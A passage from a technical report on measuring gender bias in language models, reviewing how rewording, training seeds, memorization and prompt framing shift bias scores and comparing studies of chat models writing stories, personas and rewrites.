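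The three ChatGPT sets are more informative on this point because they share the same 500 starting words. As the sentences got longer, the lean towards men almost disappeared in OPT and Mixtral, became a slight lean towards women in Llama-2, and hardly changed in OLMo. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on the model, although longer sentences also contain more content besides the starting word.

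Belem and colleagues could not explain the remaining preferences. They looked for hidden patterns in the sentences and tried grouping similar ones, but found nothing obvious. Context categories such as work and emotion may therefore miss part of what drives a score.

### The same subject in different surroundings

A novel describes its characters' rooms, clothes and food, which an encyclopedia usually leaves out. These details can change the score even if the sentence is about the same thing. Chen and colleagues found an average shift of 0.66 for gendered things that were only nearby. That shift nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped pronoun and is larger than the whole conditional effect in the invented example.

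Of the 124 things, 119 moved the pronouns in the stereotyped direction. Stereotypically feminine things had a larger effect, moving the four models by 0.81 to 1.02 towards feminine words, while masculine ones moved them by 0.08 to 0.55 towards masculine words. If this holds in longer text, a cosmetics counter in the background of a scene would affect the result more than a hardware store.

Some of that imbalance may come from the comparison sentences. Things with no gender stereotype, such as a coffee shop, also moved the models towards feminine words, by 0.11 to 0.23, so the figures for feminine things are probably a little too high.

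Chen and colleagues used short sentences with one gendered detail in each, because natural passages contain many cues at once. Their experiment shows how setting can produce a conditional effect, but not how large the effect would be on a page of a novel, where dozens of details may reinforce or cancel each other.

A researcher can isolate the effect of style by writing the same event in encyclopedic and literary styles, with the same details, and comparing the scores. For example, "Marwood became director in 1970" could become a scene in which Marwood reads the letter of appointment. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

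### How much rewording changes a score

One possible objection is that bias scores change with almost any rewording, so a gap between two corpora needs no special explanation. Seshadri and colleagues provide much of the evidence. Besides the trait templates described earlier, they reworded seven templates for a version of RoBERTa that classifies sentences as positive or negative. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". For each wording, they tested whether the model rated sentences about one gender, men or women, as significantly more positive.

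The verdict changed for 13 of the 40 new wordings, or about one third. In nine cases a significant lean towards men became insignificant, and in three an insignificant difference became a significant lean towards men. Only one wording reversed the lean. Most of the changed results therefore only gained or lost statistical significance, which even a small change in the score can cause.

Seshadri and colleagues found a clearer reversal in another task. The model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the right answer was always that it was impossible to tell. With the original template, the model gave this answer 11.4 percentage points less often for women than for men. When the researchers changed the sentences from active to passive voice, the model gave it 17.5 points more often for women.

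Rewording sentences written by crowd workers can also change the result. Kwon and Mihindukulasooriya (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Pseudo-log-likelihood Bias Measures for Masked Language Models*, took the first 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and paraphrased the stereotyped part of each in three to five ways. For example, "bad at saving money" became "bad at pinching pennies". For the gender pairs, the direction of the model's preference stayed the same in 71% of cases for DistilBERT, 67% for BERT, 43% for RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Most of the differences in log-likelihood were between −0.25 and 0.25, so a small change could reverse them.

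Some of the instability is ordinary variation between repeated answers to the same question. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models about statements using five equivalent wordings of a question, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. With any three of the wordings, an average of 10.5% changed. When it asked an identical question three times, 6.3% still changed. The identical questions covered a smaller sample, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary variation could account for more than half of the apparent effect of three wordings. The log-odds tests in this report mostly avoid this problem because they read the probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer.

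Other changes in a prompt have a consistent direction. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt included an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. They measured the change in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as:

change = ½ × sum of |new probability − old probability|

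The measure runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change) and averaged about 0.5 for most of the models. Prompts that looked more like a gender test made "they" more probable and "he" less probable. A prompt that asks for a "gendered pronoun" is not really a paraphrase of one that doesn't, so this result is weak evidence of random noise and better evidence that a model can respond systematically to the kind of text it sees.

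The effects of rewording average out over a large sample if they raise some sentences' scores and lower others, but not if they move most scores in the same direction. In the trait templates, changing "is" to "was" tripled the share of positive traits that RoBERTa associated more strongly with men. A corpus of past-tense novels would produce such an effect in thousands of sentences, and a larger sample would only measure it more precisely. This would be a real conditional effect of tense, but reporting it as a difference in how the model treats women in fiction would be misleading.

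### How much training runs differ

Bias scores also vary between models that learned from the same text. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers a model starts with and the random order in which it takes the text. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* compares five runs of BERT on templates about 923 professions. The scores of individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between any two runs.

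Within a single training run of RoBERTa, the ratio of "he" to "she" also kept changing for every profession long after the model had stopped improving at predicting words. The standard deviation of this ratio was between 21% and 95% of its average, depending on the profession.

Averages over many sentences are steadier. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed. The models preferred the stereotypical sentence in 56.9% to 61.3% of the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and in 62.7% to 67.5% of those in StereoSet. Scores could differ more between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In a larger Pythia model, the gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 62.8% to 55.9% between one tested checkpoint and the next.

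The differences may come more from the tests than from the models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models and studied them alongside five existing ones. They also found large differences in gender bias scores between seeds, but suspect that these mainly reflect small tests and poor test sentences. They did not check this by testing the same models with better sentences.

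Variation between training seeds limits what a gap between corpora can show about a type of model. It cannot explain a gap found within one saved copy, because the same copy processes both corpora. If one copy of BERT scores higher on Wikipedia than on fiction, a copy trained with a different seed might show a smaller gap, but that would not change the result for the first copy.

The reversals in Belem and colleagues' table seem less vulnerable to this problem than small differences are. They also tested a version of Pythia 12B trained on the same text with duplicates removed. In that version, the lean towards women on the shortest ChatGPT sentences grew from 21 to 49 points and the lean towards men on WinoBias grew from 55 to 72, but neither lean changed direction.

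### When a gap is larger than the noise

To show that a model responds differently to two corpora, a study needs a confidence interval for the gap itself. As with the TED talks and news articles, significant bias in only one of the two is not enough. For independent sentences, the usual approximation is:

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × √(s_W² ÷ n_W + s_F² ÷ n_F)

*s* is the standard deviation of the sentence scores in a corpus, and *n* is the number of sentences. With 1,000 sentences from each corpus and a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval for the invented gap is 0.91 ± 0.13.

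Sentences from one novel are not independent, however, because they share characters, setting and style. Suppose the fiction sentences come from 50 novels, 20 from each, and scores within a novel have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the fiction average is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as it would be if the sentences were independent, and the interval widens to ±0.18. With 500 sentences from each of two novels, it would be far wider. A study can account for this by resampling whole books and articles instead of single sentences.

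Detecting a small gap in accuracy takes a large sample. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considered a system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on others. Establishing that gap with 95% confidence would take 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias. WinoBias is only large enough to establish a difference of 9.75 points or more. The calculation is cautious because it assumes the greatest possible variance. Tests that compare two versions of the same sentence usually need fewer examples, since much of the variation between sentences cancels out.

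This kind of confidence interval accounts for the choice of sentences but not their wording. To measure the effect of wording, the researcher can paraphrase each sentence several times in the same style and recalculate the gap for each set of paraphrases. The researcher can also split each corpus at random into two groups of books or articles. The gap between Wikipedia and fiction should clearly exceed the gap between the two halves of either corpus.

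To support a claim about BERT in general, the gap must also appear across several training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT trained with different random seeds for this purpose, along with a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that resamples both the training runs and the test examples.

Finally, if the study claims that style matters, the conditional effect needs its own interval, because the composition effect alone could put the total gap well above the noise. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* notes that many methods for dividing up such gaps give no confidence intervals. Uncertainty is likely to be greatest for categories that are rare in one corpus, such as crying in Wikipedia, and these categories are often the most interesting to compare.

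### Test sentences that the model learned from

If a model was trained on some of the test sentences, a gap well above the noise can still have little to do with stereotypes. A model that has memorized a sentence may restore its original pronoun, regardless of which gender it associates with the subject.

Even a little memorization can affect the average score. Suppose a model has memorized 5% of the test sentences from Wikipedia and makes the original pronoun in each about 150 times as probable as the other, for a log-odds score of +5 if the original is masculine or −5 if it is feminine. If 80% of the originals are masculine, as in the Wikipedia part of BUG, the memorized sentences add 0.05 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = 0.15 to the corpus score. In a fiction sample with equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals, they would add zero. Memorization would then create a gap of 0.15 between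 the two scores even if the model otherwise responded to both kinds of text in the same way.

Balancing the original pronouns in both corpora removes this gap. The tester can also compare the scores of originally masculine and originally feminine sentences within each category. If the scores differ greatly even after the tester has removed names and other clues, the model may be remembering the text, or the tester may have missed some clues. Using text written after the model's training data ends prevents the model from remembering it, unless the new text repeats older text.

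Overlap between the test text and the training text can matter even if the model has memorised no whole sentence. Yahia and colleagues checked whether OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B favoured stereotypical sentences more strongly when the words in them often occurred together in the model's training corpus. After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, they found no correlation before training, but a positive one on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet from step 2,000 onwards. A test corpus that resembles the training corpus will contain many of the word combinations behind these associations. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the researchers did not remove any training text to see whether the preferences changed.

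Word counts in the training corpus also leave much unexplained. Belem and colleagues had used the Pile to filter out gendered words, so they expected models trained on it to be more neutral than others. But on the shortest ChatGPT sentences, GPT-J was neutral in 40% of pairs and Pythia 6.9B in only 12%, although both were trained on the Pile. Llama-2 70B, trained on a different collection, was neutral in 37%. A tester therefore cannot correct for overlap simply by counting words in the training corpus.

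## Whether the effect holds for chat models and longer writing

A chat model starts as a model that predicts the next word. Its developers then train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This extra training may change how the model treats gender. It also leads people to use the model differently, mostly by asking it to write something.

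When a chat model writes, the request takes the place of the source corpus, so a request for a bedtime story will produce different situations from a request for a customer profile. In a test built from a corpus, an author has already fixed the situation and the model supplies only the gendered word, whereas a chat model writing from a request supplies both. A difference between its stories and its articles can therefore combine a composition effect and a conditional effect, even if both requests name the same occupation. Longer text adds less information than its length suggests, because once the model has called a character Sarah, the later pronouns follow from the name.

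### Three kinds of writing about the same jobs

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, examined whether short bias tests predict what chat models do in ordinary use. They took 40 occupations from WinoBias, half of them held mostly by women and half mostly by men, and requested three kinds of text about each:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job
- a user persona, which is a short profile of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product
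- a paragraph for people learning English

The short test gave the model only the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine next words. For each occupation, let *d* be the masculine share minus the feminine share. In the short test these are shares of probability, and in the longer tasks they are shares of the generated texts. Lum and colleagues combined the values of *d* into three scores:

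neutrality = average of |d|

skew = average of d

stereotype = average of s × d

Here *s* is 1 for occupations held mostly by men and −1 for those held mostly by women. A model that wrote only about men would score 1 on neutrality and skew, but 0 on stereotype, because the two halves of the list would cancel out.

They ran the three writing tasks on nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. They could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so they ran the short test on only the other seven. The table shows how well the models' ranks on the short test matched their ranks on each writing task. A correlation of 1 means the models ranked in the same order on both, and −1 means they ranked in reverse order.

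| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that the short tests are not significantly correlated with the longer tasks. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate relationship. The result does not support using short tests in place of realistic ones, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

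The same caution applies to their example of choosing a model. Across the nine combinations of task and score, the model that looked least biased on the short test was never the least biased on the writing task. Choosing a model at random would be right about one time in seven, and would miss all nine times about a quarter of the time.

The correlations among the writing tasks are more relevant to the effect of domain, because only the kind of text changes, not the models or occupations. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A model's rank on bedtime stories therefore barely predicted its rank on the other two tasks. However, the sample is only nine models, and all three tasks involve invented people, so they do not compare fiction with factual writing.

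### A similar order of occupations, but a different default

Lum and colleagues also compared the tasks occupation by occupation for the three Llama-2 models, which gives 40 data points per model instead of seven or nine in all. They describe these correlations as mostly close to zero. That is not true of the most reliable figures, which average ten wordings of the short test and ten of each writing task:

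| Model | Score | Short test and stories | Short test and personas | Short test and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Skew | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | Stereotype | −0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2 13B | Skew | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 13B | Stereotype | −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2 70B | Skew | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 70B | Stereotype | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

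All the skew correlations are positive, meaning that occupations that leaned towards men in the short test also tended to do so in the writing tasks. Construction workers and carpenters were at the male end, and housekeepers and receptionists at the female end. The stereotype correlations are strongly positive for personas and exercises but negative for stories.

A different default in stories could explain this combination. Suppose *d* is +0.8 for carpenters and −0.2 for receptionists in the short test, and +0.2 and −0.8 in stories. Carpenters are the more masculine occupation in both, so the skew scores agree. But the stereotype scores are 0.8 for carpenters and 0.2 for receptionists in the short test, and the reverse in stories. The model's associations with the two jobs are unchanged, and only its general lean has moved, in this case towards women. The same thing would happen if the model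 leaned towards women in the short test and moved towards men in stories. Lum and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits what other researchers have found in stories.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten chat models for the opening of a story about a person with a given job, and collected 75 openings from each model for each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name, using software that was right in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked by hand. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in five.

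Yet the order of the occupations still followed stereotypes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues compared each model's ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each occupation seems, and with the actual share of men in the US workforce. They used Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of occupations in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the workforce figures. Their tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with the ratings and from 0.34 to 0.66 with the workforce figures. A tau of 0.57 means that about 78% of the pairs were in the same order. For GPT-4o the difference was slight (0.57 and 0.54), so its output may reflect either one.

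These models write about more women than men, but they still place women in some jobs much more readily than in others, a difference that counting characters alone would miss. Chen, Zhan and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF raised the number of women. As evidence, they point to GPT-2 XL, which had neither and wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also older and smaller than GPT-4o and learned from different text. A better test would compare a current model before and after the extra training.

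### GPT-4o in three kinds of story

The lean towards women does not extend to all fiction, even in a single model. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked five models for stories simple enough for a child to understand. They counted the gendered words and names in each story and subtracted the feminine share from the masculine share. When the request specified nothing else, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, so about 72% of the gendered words were masculine. When the request included a personality trait that psychologists link to women, such as empathy, the gap fell to about 0.23, which is still a lean towards men.

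Stories about animals leaned further towards masculine characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue lines like "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They varied the animal, the place and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and collected 23,800 stories. On average, the models gave the animal no gender in 57.2% of stories, usually by calling it "it" or repeating a noun such as "the bear". They made it masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%.

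The table compares GPT-4o's results in the three studies.

| Story requested from GPT-4o | Result | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Opening about a person with a given job (Chen, Zhan and colleagues) | Mostly women | Main characters' names |
| Simple story for a child (Masoudian and colleagues) | 72% masculine, 28% feminine | Gendered words in the whole story |
| A few sentences about a talking animal (Finkley and colleagues) | 40% masculine, 3% feminine, 57% neither | Pronouns for the animal |

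This comparison can only suggest that the kind of story matters, because the studies counted different things and may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Still, a change in counting method seems unlikely to turn a large majority of women into a large majority of men. All three requests were for fiction, so someone testing how a chat model treats gender "in fiction" could get opposite results from two reasonable choices of story.

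For comparison, 1,327 people received a similar request for an animal story, always with the river as the setting. They made the animal masculine in 39.8% of stories and feminine in 13.4%. In the models' river stories, the figures were 31.6% and 2.8%. The models avoided gender more often than people did, which reduced the share of feminine animals proportionally far more than the share of masculine ones. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language as a guard against bias. If so, that training left in place a strong masculine default when the models do choose a gender.

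The story's setting made little difference. Finkley and colleagues included a kitchen because kitchens are associated with women, but only 1.8% of the animals in kitchen stories were feminine, compared with 2.4% on a farm. A background detail that changes the pronouns a next-word model predicts may therefore have less effect when the model is writing about an animal. The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o from the same company and 11.5% for OLMo 3.

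### Stories for daughters and stories for sons

Counting characters misses differences in what the stories are about. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences by comparing stories for a daughter with stories for a son, using otherwise identical requests. It covers 16 models, 35 countries of family origin, 12 narrators (such as a mother, uncle or teacher) and the two listeners, with five stories for each combination. Of the resulting 67,200 stories, 62,873 were usable.

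They counted words for *agency*, which is about pursuing goals and getting things done, and for *communion*, which is about warmth and relationships with others. They compared the rates as:

log-rate ratio = log (rate in stories for sons ÷ rate in stories for daughters)

After adjustment for the model, country and narrator, stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words (log ratios of 0.082 and −0.069). Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent in stories for sons, and words for sociability were 14.4% less frequent. Career words were more than twice as frequent in stories for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

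The differences in agency and communion are small but consistent. Averaged over the models, they had the same direction for all 35 countries and all 12 narrators. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance shifted towards agency for sons, though the shift for Mistral 7B was too small to be certain. The shift in GPT-4.1 came from using fewer communion words for sons and almost the same number of agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words and almost the same number of communion words.

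Word counts are only a rough guide to how a story reads. Three people also judged 50 pairs of stories, and their judgments of communion matched the word counts fairly well (correlation 0.67). For agency, the match was weak (0.25) and not statistically significant. A story may show a heroine acting bravely without using any of the words on the list. The counts also cover every character in a story, so they do not show whether the hero or someone else was warm.

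The experiment covers only bedtime stories, so it cannot show whether the difference is specific to fiction. A similar experiment could ask for a factual article about volcanoes for a daughter or a son. If the wording differed there too, the bias would be about the listener and not limited to fiction.

### The same message as journalism and as humour

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) come closest to the test of style proposed earlier, which describes the same event in two styles. They had 100 people write 640 short texts, mostly messages, emails and notes. Each text is about a person identified by a name (Leslie), job (a firefighter), title (Miss Wren) or family relationship (someone's husband). The texts refer to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun.

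They then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier. They checked whether each new version added a gender for the person when the original gave none, or changed the one it gave. One message contained no clue to a social worker's gender, but Gemini's humorous version mentioned "her presence" and "the nice lady".

When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. If the job or name had no strong association with either gender, they added "he" more often than "she". GPT-4o's occupation stories showed the opposite tendency, but this is again a comparison across studies, and rewriting a note is a very different task from inventing a character.

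Both models treated gender similarly in the two styles. Each pair of rewrites came from the same original, so the two styles covered the same subjects, and the similarity is evidence against a large conditional effect of style. This evidence is limited, though. Kotek and colleagues describe their experiment as a small case study and report no statistical test of the difference between styles. Funny emails and journalistic versions of people's notes also differ from novels and encyclopedia entries. The original fixed most of the content, so the models had less room to vary than they would in a new story.

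ProText and the study by Lum and colleagues are therefore compatible. Lum and colleagues let the models invent the person and the events, and found that a model's rank depended on the task. ProText supplied both and found little difference. The kind of text may matter mainly because it affects what the model writes about, but no study has tested this by using both methods with the same models.

### Short questions to ten models

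Differences between tasks also appear in newer models. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave two short tasks to ten chat models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Neither task uses factual prose, and both are closer to a question set than to a story.

In one task, models were given a childish sentence, for example about a doll or a Superman figure, and had to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. All the models mostly followed the stereotype, but some broke it more often in one direction. Mistral Small 4 attributed about 39% of masculine sentences to girls and about 16% of feminine ones to boys. Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl, but attributed about 25% of feminine ones to boys. For five of the ten models, the two rates did not differ significantly.

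In the other task, the model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5, which was almost perfectly balanced in the writing task, gave average ratings of 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. DeepSeek V4-Flash was clearly imbalanced in the writing task but answered 7 to every version of the moral question.

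A tester would reach a different verdict on GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek depending on which of these tasks they used. Although both tasks come from one study, they don't provide a comparison of domains, because guessing who likes dolls and judging whether violence is acceptable concern different attitudes. A model could be biased in one and not the other even if every question had the same style. The experiment is better evidence that chat models differ from each other, so comparing one model's stories with another model's answers can't show whether the kind of text matters.

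### When a prompt looks like a bias test

Apart from differences in subject and style, a question about gender looks much more like a bias test than a story does. As described earlier, Gao and Kreiss found that signs of a bias test move probability from "he" to "they" in chat models. The probability of "she" also rose relative to "he", but by less than half as much as that of "they".

Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. The change was around 0.6 in most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, however, responded more to instructions. The effects also looked larger when the researchers had the models choose a pronoun than when they measured the probabilities, because a small shift in probability can change the choice.

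Gao and Kreiss also repeated two published bias tests with prompts that made gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed. This can happen without the models recognising that they are being tested, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim that they do. Many bias tests and discussions of them are online, so a model could have learned that "they" is common in that kind of text.

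This effect could easily pass for a domain effect. The invented figures below show how often a model uses "he" for a person of unstated gender:

| Kind of text | Request does not mention gender | Request mentions gender |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 60% | 40% |
| Factual question | 60% | 40% |

The kind of text makes no difference to this model. But suppose one researcher asks for stories without mentioning gender, and another asks factual questions such as "Is this engineer a man or a woman?" They would report 60% and 40%, and fiction would seem to bring out a masculine bias that factual text did not. They would need to test all four combinations of text type and wording to see that the difference came from the wording.

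The study by Lum and colleagues has this problem. Their persona request asked for the person's gender, and their English exercise asked for plenty of third-person pronouns, while the bedtime story request mentioned neither. Stories also differed most from the other tasks, and some of that difference may come from the mention of gender rather than from storytelling. The mention of gender cannot explain all of it, because the short test did not mention gender either, and its stereotype scores still matched those of the personas and exercises better than those of the stories.

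Models are less likely to have recognized ProText as a test, because both of its requests were ordinary rewriting tasks that mentioned neither gender nor a test. Test recognition also makes the occupation stories hard to explain. If story requests differed only in not looking like a test, "he" should be more common in stories, but Chen, Zhan and colleagues found mostly women. The animal stories do fit the explanation, since they looked nothing like a standard bias test and were strongly masculine. But an old habit of calling animals "he", which the human writers shared, would produce the same result.

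### Encyclopedia entries and fiction from one chat model

No published study appears to have asked one chat model to write both encyclopedia entries and fiction and compared how it treats gender in each. The closest comparisons within a single study come from Lum and colleagues, who compared stories, personas and exercises, and Kotek and colleagues, who compared journalism and humour. Other comparisons of fiction with factual writing rely on separate studies, which usually used different models and measures.

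The experiment would cost little to run. A researcher could ask the same model for an encyclopedia entry and a short story about an invented chemist called Marsh who becomes head of a department, without mentioning gender in either request. Repeating this for many occupations and events would show whether the genre changes the default, the order of the occupations, or both. To separate style from content, the researcher could then remove the names and pronouns from each text and have the model rewrite the stories as entries and the entries as stories.

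The request has to specify an invented person. If it asks only for "an encyclopedia entry about a chemist", the model may well write about Marie Curie or Linus Pauling, while the same request for a story would usually produce a made-up character. The gender in the entry would then depend on which famous chemists appear most often in the model's training data. That is also worth measuring, but it is different from which gender the model gives a chemist when no facts determine it.

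## How to choose and report test domains

The choice of test domains depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate a model's bias in one particular use, a tester needs text like the text the model will handle there, even if it covers only a few subjects. A search for biases that nobody has suspected needs domains that differ from each other in their context categories, whether or not anyone will use the model on such text. Wikipedia and novels together suit such a search, but they would be a poor choice for testing a model that screens job applications.

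### Estimating bias in a known use

The simplest method is to sample text from the model's actual use. For a model that sorts customer complaints, this means real complaints in the proportions in which they arrive. For a chat model that writes bedtime stories, it means requests for stories, because Lum and colleagues found that short tests poorly predicted bias in longer writing.

Suitable real text can be scarce. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025), in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*, needed texts that named a person so that they could replace the name with others. Only 475 of 8,851 tweets and 1,101 of 20,000 comments from Wikipedia Talk, the pages where editors discuss articles, qualified. So the researchers tried to imitate each domain by having a language model rewrite existing template sentences in its style.

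The researchers started with 144 templates about emotions, such as "[person] is angry", and 864 templates designed to test detectors of abusive language. They filled in each template with a name or a phrase like "my sister". They then showed a model 15 real texts from the domain and asked it to rewrite the sentence in that style, keeping the meaning and emotion and mentioning the person exactly once. In the style of Twitter, "[person] is angry" might become "[person] is losing it fr". Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3 each rewrote both sets for both domains.

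The models under test were classifiers that rate how positive or how abusive a text is. For each group of people, such as women or men, Quiroga and colleagues calculated:

group value = 1 − |average rating for the group − average rating for all groups|

A value of 1 means that the classifier's average rating for sentences about the group equals the overall average. In the paper's example, the overall average is 0.199. Sentences with Spanish, American and French names average 0.207, 0.193 and 0.196, which gives values of 0.992, 0.994 and 0.997. Quiroga and colleagues then checked whether templates and real text gave similar values.

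For nationality, the correlation between the original templates and real text was as low as 0.49 with the emotion templates and 0.24 with the abuse templates. The rewritten versions generally matched real text better. For gender, the rewritten templates were closer to real text in every comparison, but there was little room for improvement because even the largest errors were only about 0.01 for the emotion templates and 0.03 for the abuse templates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

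The formula also ignores the direction of a bias. Suppose a classifier rates women's sentences 0.02 higher than men's in the templates and 0.02 lower in real tweets. Both groups get a value of 0.99 each time, so the templates appear to match the tweets perfectly even though the bias has reversed. The results show that rewriting improves estimates of the size of a bias, but not that it correctly identifies which gender is favoured. They also don't apply directly to encyclopedia articles, which are written in a very different style from editors' discussions.

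### Bias from the rewriting model

A language model that writes test sentences may add its own stylistic patterns to them. Real tweets in the experiment contained 0.37 emojis on average, compared with 6.20 in tweets by the smaller Llama model and 3.08 in those by the larger one. Mixtral's tweets were close to the real ones in emoji use, at 0.38, but mentioned other users only 0.15 times per tweet, compared with 0.85 in real tweets. Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can also change a sentence's meaning, and they leave for future work the question of whether it introduces new biases.

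When a template called for a name, they filled it with a common American man's name before rewriting, because earlier research had found fewer negative associations with such names. This is a particular problem for gender tests, because a model that rewrites "Michael is angry" may add details it associates with angry men, and those details stay when "Michael" becomes "Emily". A tester could have the model rewrite each template twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and check whether the two versions give different scores.

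Models also tend to write positive sentences. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had language models write sentences for testing sentiment classifiers, and 78% to 93% were positive. The researchers corrected this by asking for extra versions with negations or antonyms. Without such a correction, a model's imitation of fiction might contain few scenes of shame, fear or quarrelling, which are a main reason for including fiction.

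The choice of model for writing test sentences also matters. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 because other models often produced repetitive or less controlled sentences. A tester can guard against the quirks of any one model by using at least two and comparing each one's output with a small sample of real text. The model under test should not be one of them, because it might assign unusually high probability to its own phrasing.

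### Searching for unknown biases

To search widely without testing every available corpus, the tester can choose domains one at a time according to the context categories they add. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the context categories, including "other" for sentences that fit nowhere else.
2. Draw a sample of equal size from each candidate corpus and count the usable sentences in each category.
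3. Decide how many sentences a category needs.
4. Start with one domain, then repeatedly add the one that fills the largest gap.
5. Stop when new domains no longer reveal new biases.

For the third step, suppose the log-odds scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tester wants to estimate each category's average to within 0.2. This takes (1.96 × 1.5 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 216 independent sentences. If the tester takes five sentences from each novel, with the same correlation of 0.1 within a novel as in the earlier example, the number rises by a factor of 1.4, to about 300.

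The table shows invented counts of usable sentences, already adjusted for this, so that 220 is enough in any domain.

| Context category | Wikipedia | News | Novels | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,900 | 1,500 | 400 | 700 |
| Sport | 1,500 | 900 | 20 | 300 |
| Family | 700 | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Arguments at home | 30 | 150 | 800 | 900 |
| Emotion | 40 | 120 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Appearance | 30 | 60 | 700 | 150 |

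If the tester starts with Wikipedia, the last three categories are short by 190, 180 and 190 sentences, a total of 560. News would supply 330 of these, forum posts 520 and novels all 560, so the tester adds novels next.

Each category now has enough sentences from at least one domain, but four have enough from only one. If the model favours "she" in emotional sentences from novels, the tester cannot tell whether the emotion or the style of novels is responsible. Forum posts would provide a second domain for sport, arguments and emotion, while news would provide one only for sport. The tester therefore adds forum posts and reports that the results for appearance come only from novels.

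A list of categories has the same weakness as template tests, because it may leave out subjects the tester didn't think of. Asking a language model for a list may not help. When Kardkovács and colleagues' system proposed concepts for a gender test, it repeated familiar stereotypes, linking "he" to leaders, engineers and sports, and "she" to nurturers, homemakers and crafts. A better safeguard is to read the sentences under "other" with the most extreme scores and create new categories for any subjects they share.

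For the last step, a bias could count as new if the average score in a category is at least 0.2 in either direction, the confidence interval excludes zero, and earlier domains showed either no such bias in that category or the opposite one. Testing six categories in four domains means 24 tests, and about one of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the model had no bias. The tester should therefore look for biases in half of the books or articles and confirm them in the other half. It is reasonable to stop after two domains in a row reveal no new bias, though a subject missing from all the tested domains could still reveal one.

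### Combining scores from several domains

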